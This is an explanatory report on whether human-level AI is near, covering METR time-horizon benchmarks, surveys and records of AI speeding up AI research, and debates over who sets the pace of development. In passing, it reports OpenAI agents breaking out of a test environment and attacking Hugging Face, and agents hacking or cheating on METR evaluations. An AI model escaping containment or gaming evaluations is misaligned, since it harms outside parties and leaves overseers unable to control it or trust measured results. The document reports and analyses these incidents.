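# Whether Human-Level AI Could Arrive Within a Few Years, and Who Should Decide How Fast It Is Built

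## What is claimed, and who sets the pace now

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and applies them to many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing programs and operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time and the few companies that build them, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Leaders of these companies say that human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), may be close. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts company leaders among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years.

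In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits the term "AGI" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Todd adds that only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference, and about 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for.

### How companies make a frontier system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of AI development. At the centre of this process is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Engineers call the strengths of these connections weights. The network learns from examples rather than from rules written by people. Each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly.

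The first and largest stage is pre-training. Developers gather and clean a vast amount of material, much of it from the internet, and train the network on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text. To do that well across textbooks, code and novels, it has to learn a great deal about language and the world. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

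The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine. They do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human preferences and, in a newer variant, from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Through 2025, more of the gains came from this kind of refinement, and from extra computing when the model is used, than from making models bigger. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a memory, a web browser and a way to run programs, so that it can work as an agent, an AI system that takes many steps by itself.

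All of this uses compute, the computing power companies need to train AI, run it for customers and test research ideas. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies do it. Others can follow more cheaply by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads abilities quickly, but it cannot by itself push the frontier forward because it needs an existing teacher.

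In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further and treats compute as the main cause of progress, arguing that whoever has the most compute tends to discover the new algorithms. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because it is produced by repeating one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

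Pachocki also concedes that current algorithms generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure. Training can reward a model millions of times using a check that a computer runs in seconds, but not using a judgement that takes a year to prove right or wrong. Clean tasks, such as repairing a program so that its tests pass, have a clear goal and an outcome that someone can check quickly. Messy tasks, such as running a clinic or deciding which line of research deserves the next two years, have vague goals, slow feedback and many surprises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting profile of abilities "jagged", since the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at something basic. Much of the dispute over how near human-level AI is concerns whether the methods that have worked on clean tasks will also work on messy ones.

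### Four versions of the claim

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes how Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since rewritten the company's principles to give AGI less prominence, but the definition is still widely used. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly spoke of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The definition's weak point is the word "most". Sarma and colleagues note that the definition leaves open which tasks count and how many a system must master, so two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

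The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the graded scale used by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including rare feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. To pass the test Legg proposes, a system must first complete a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams with full access to its workings must then spend months looking for a weak point and find none. A system with uneven abilities could meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most economically valuable work", and still fail Legg's test because of a single gap.

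A third version concerns a single occupation, AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) explains that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. It might be useless as a lawyer or a site manager, but it matters because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, and those successors do the next round. AI already helps to build AI by writing code and running experiments; Sarma and colleagues put the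 threshold at systems that automate all or nearly all of the work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but has chosen not to because automating AI research and safety research is more urgent. Whether the loop would run fast is disputed, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

The last version, superintelligence, is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. It lies at the far end of Legg's scale, and people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement think it could come soon after human-level AI. Altman already treats it as a practical matter. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a 30 November post in which he calls for limits on how far such systems may exceed people, limits that could loosen as safety measures improve.

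### How a definition moves a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The team asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers. The average of these curves reached 50% in 2047, based on 1,714 responses. The team also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. That average reached 50% in 2116, based on 774 responses.

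These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation by the same day. Yet respondents placed the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found a similar gap.

Several people have tried to explain why respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come later than the automation of every task. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, Todd wonders whether respondents imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, where customers want a human being. But the question told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Sarma and colleagues, in a review largely drafted by language models and then checked by the researchers, say that the later date requires economic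 deployment as well as capability. The question ruled that out too, with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents skipped the instructions. They also note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job such as surgeon may make full automation feel further away than thinking about "every task" does. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

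The answers changed with the wording of the question even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The estimated wait for a 50% chance of machines that beat people at every task was 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second. A date for AGI therefore means little without its definition and, if it comes from a survey, the question respondents answered.

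Some forecasts differ because they concern different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it visibly changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so past delays may not be a good guide to how long AI will take.

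### Who sets the pace now

A handful of companies mostly set the pace now. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pre-training its next model from November until January, or later if its safety work fell short. He said no specific incident prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press story that WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

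OpenAI made a comparable choice in the summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in August it confined Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the week after the August restriction, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed, while other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. So a company can hold back one model and leave its total research computing almost unchanged. OpenAI also writes that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and those people work at OpenAI.

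Investors have influence because compute is expensive and they pay for it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the largest such offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept a slower pace. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost".

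Governments can restrict the companies, but so far they have done so only in part. At the start of 2026, managing AI risks was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law. In the United States, the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some of the companies' own leaders want stricter rules. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such appeals by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

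The public has no settled role in these decisions, though OpenAI has said that it should. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, but added, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". In September 2026 the company wrote again that AGI must be democratically governed.

### Three questions that people run together

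Whether human-level AI is near is a factual question that tests, experiments and track records can help answer. How fast to build it depends on those facts and on how much weight a person gives to the benefits, the dangers and the risk that a rival builds it first. Who should decide is a question of legitimate authority.

People who agree about how soon human-level AI could arrive can still disagree about how fast to build it and who should decide. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but disagree because they weigh security against innovation differently. Actual disagreements are similar. Pachocki expects AI to drive more and more of its own development within a few years, and concludes that companies should slow down until they share safety standards. Bessent thinks that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing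 else matters", and concludes that America must not pause. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

As Pachocki argues, AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, if it surpasses them at enough things. So a person who thinks AGI is decades away may still want limits on how quickly AI gets better at, for example, breaking into computer systems.

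The date AGI arrives limits who can decide how fast it is built, since some procedures take time. If AGI were two years away, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come too late. But a short deadline does not show that companies should decide, and a public vote might favour speed as easily as caution. Someone can approve of Anthropic's six-week delay and still object to Anthropic having made the decision.

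## Tests of AI: rising scores, longer tasks and solved problems

People who think human-level AI is near usually point first to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Scores on these benchmarks keep rising. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's own results, reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the model scored 69.9% on the software engineering benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% when it can use tools.

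A percentage like that is hard to translate into a statement about work. Benchmark scores also stop separating the best models once those models solve nearly every task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave both problems as reasons for a new measure. Researchers had no common scale for comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7, from 2025. To provide one, METR graded each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

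### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR describes how it measures time horizons on a results page that it updates from time to time, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure starts with a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples.

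METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people usually attempt each task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a usable time this way, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

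METR then connects the model to software that lets it take actions, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and has the model attempt each task in six independent runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. In its original form the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

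where p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. At 50% the left side is zero, which makes the horizon 2 to the power α/β. METR finds the 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always shorter.

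A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

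### The trend, and where it leads

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists models' horizons at 50% success. The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). When METR first fitted a trend, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024 (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In January 2026, it revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to about 131 days, a little over four months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

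In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The table below starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and projects forward at both rates. A working month is 167 hours, about 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings.

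| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Date, doubling every four months | Date, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

The first row can already be compared with a result. METR updated its figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra in September, so its result is close to the faster column. The comparison is loose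 because METR had added much longer tasks to the suite by then.

The later rows assume that the trend continues, but the method gives no reason why it should, because METR uses each model's release date only to place it on the chart. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute. The November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

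### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that can place pupils on one scale even if they sat different exams. The method estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together, choosing the values that best match the record of which systems solved which tests. As Nguyen and Fithian note, however, points on the index do not correspond to any outside quantity, such as human time.

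The iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which summarises figures OpenAI published in November, reports Epoch's estimate that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, finds that among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a rise of about five index points. By this rough conversion, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months, close to what METR measures directly. The agreement makes it less likely that METR's trend comes from a quirk of its tasks. But both kinds of benchmark tend to use tasks with answers a machine can mark, so they could mislead in the same direction.

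Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, which METR's researchers analysed during 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

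dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph several ways and preferred to read it as a one-off jump with the Mythos models followed by a milder speed-up. That reading fits the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. In May, the cognitive scientist Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview, whose result on METR's chart had alarmed people, was not far off the existing trend on Epoch's index. These figures support fast, sustained progress since 2024 much better than a sudden doubling of the pace across the industry.

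### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematics results of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because no person had ever completed the tasks. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was 17.4 million lines long at first, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Anthropic also proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. This result is related to the question of whether P equals NP but does not settle it.

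According to thezvi, new proofs have kept coming quickly and Google has begun to produce them too, which makes luck a less likely explanation than it would be for a single famous proof. These successes do not show how often AI fails on open problems, because companies have little reason to announce failed attempts.

These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people already know. A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, and generations of specialists had worked on these problems, whereas METR compares models with contractors timed on a task. METR's method could not estimate a task length for the Riemann hypothesis, because it averages the times of people who succeeded and no one has solved it.

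The results do not settle whether AI can do *most* intellectual work. Mathematics is the clearest example of a clean task. Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly more than 150 years ago, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. Messy work lacks both an exact goal and an automatic check. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted it to do.

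### How well the scores translate

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The tasks leave little room for value judgements and involve no coordination with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin notes that no model in METR's 2025 data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is old, from a time when the best model METR had tested had a horizon of about an hour.

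Newer evidence points the same way, though. When METR's researchers judged the AI's work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program, success rates dropped substantially. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the results of METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, but designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research, the occupation that companies most want to automate.

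The human baseline is also weaker than it looks. The people METR times are skilled, but they start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate that Naam cites. At that speed, a 16-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about an hour and a half. A tenfold correction amounts to 3.3 doublings, which would make every date in the table 13 months later at the faster rate and 23 months later at the slower one.

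METR expects AI's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter would be ten doublings, or three to six years, behind if it improved at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but Naam cites OpenAI's and Google's internal records to argue that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in the workplace is widening.

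Marcus's main complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours at 50% but only about four hours at 80%. Halving the task length twice therefore raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1, so each halving doubles the odds. On the same curve, a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, would require tasks of about ten minutes. That figure is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and the result would depend heavily on choices in the analysis. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. A 50% success rate can still be valuable where checking is easy, since a user can run the agent again until a test passes. It is worth much less where a failure goes unnoticed or does damage.

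METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Its reviewers look for such runs and re-score them, but any they miss raise the measured time horizon, and long tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat. Cheating cannot explain the whole rise, however. The same report describes MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents now complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

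METR is also short of tasks hard enough to defeat the best models. Unless a model fails some tasks, the upper end of its fitted curve can't be pinned down. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the first suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that frontier models crossed in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours.

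Because so few tasks decide the result, small choices in the analysis matter. METR found and fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and the correction cut some of them by 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A factor of 2.3 shifts the dates in the table by about five months at the faster rate, so such an error matters less to the forecast than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time.

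Nguyen and Fithian found a different fault. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and o1 are near opposite ends of that range, so some of the apparent progress between them was probably easy to make. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again and the rapid doubling has continued, so this fault cannot explain the recent pace.

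Longer tasks would fix the shortage, but people have to do them first to measure how long they take. Thirty tasks of a working month each, with four people attempting every one, would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's full-time work. If the current trend continues, the best models might be able to do even longer tasks by the time METR had the results. The November suite therefore includes tasks for which METR estimated the human time, and the chart will depend more on the accuracy of those estimates as tasks get longer.

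## How much AI already speeds up AI research: experiments and company records

Benchmarks measure how well AI does tasks that someone prepared for it. The claim that human-level AI is near depends just as much on how much these systems already speed up AI researchers. The cleanest way to find out is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR did that with programmers in 2025, and the result contradicted the predictions of both the programmers and outside experts.

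### METR's trials with programmers

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

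The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. According to IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, told IBM that the trial could not explain this gap. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, guessed that people keep pressing a button that has a 1% chance of solving everything because it is more fun than the grind.

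That slowdown is out of date, because it was measured with models from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

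METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures, because the people and jobs that AI helps most were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back particular jobs for the same reason, and one said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each job took.

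METR could assign people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of the keenest AI users would then decline to take part. For now, nobody has a trustworthy controlled estimate of how much 2026 models speed up programming, which is only one part of AI research.

### What staff report about their own speed

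Because the trial design is failing, much of the evidence comes from asking people. The Decoder reports that Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. By October, the average answer in informal Slack polls of staff using Anthropic's best internal model was about a twelvefold increase.

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring and got smaller numbers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI while believing it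 sped them up. The two groups differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial is a reason to discount the survey's estimates. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

How a company surveys its staff also matters. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. According to the rest of the title, such a gain would "radically shorten" the time its writer expects before advanced AI arrives, so the writer evidently does not take the fourfold figure at face value.

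Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company would not be 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and does nothing for the other 45%. Work that used to take 100 hours would then take about 50, so overall speed would only double. The work AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next, limits the gain.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, though the company concedes that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. If they once spent half their time on code and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output, and they would have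 no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise suggests that they can substitute code for other kinds of effort, for example by running many quick experiments where they once thought hard about one. It could also mean that much of the extra code is worth little. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject Kwa's conclusion.

A forum post from the spring, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a lower outside figure. It estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later.

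### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's September figures rest mostly on logs of what its researchers did, which avoids the problem of faulty memory, but the logs measure activity much better than progress. Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and explains that the count includes subagents, which are agents launched by other agents. An hour in which an agent pursues a bad idea counts as much as an hour in which it finds a bug. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

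Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating the results. Code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few came. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. Share of text is only a rough guide to importance, since the decision to drop a project fits in a sentence while its code fills thousands of lines. But the small share probably reflects a real division of labour, because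 OpenAI also writes that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

To find out how often the agents succeeded, OpenAI then used an AI classifier to read session records, estimate how long a person would have needed, and judge whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The phrase "automated research intern" might suggest much more independence than this, although human interns also need correcting.

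OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, requires agents to choose the research questions, which they hardly do now. OpenAI updated the figures in November with a longer series and a revised method. According to the headline of iXBT's summary, agents complete 46% of short research tasks by themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division of labour. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and in engineering it can work out a method when people give it only the goal. It falls well short at choosing goals.

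Anthropic then gave METR's researchers access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcount and code volumes. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Their central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's capability index, which is rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, as an earlier section described, and partly on evidence that is not public. Most of the team had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because each further gain is usually harder to achieve than the last.

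Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that these added models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace.

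METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the doubling. If progress runs at twice the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times that rate, and everything else would account for the remaining 0.2. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 25%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

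According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, while the size of AI's own contribution remains uncertain. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because training compute is only one input. A company can also speed up progress without any help from Claude by hiring more researchers or buying more compute for experiments. METR lists such factors among the reasons it may have overestimated AI's contribution. Two others are that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR may also have underestimated AI's contribution, since the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

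Readers cannot settle this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

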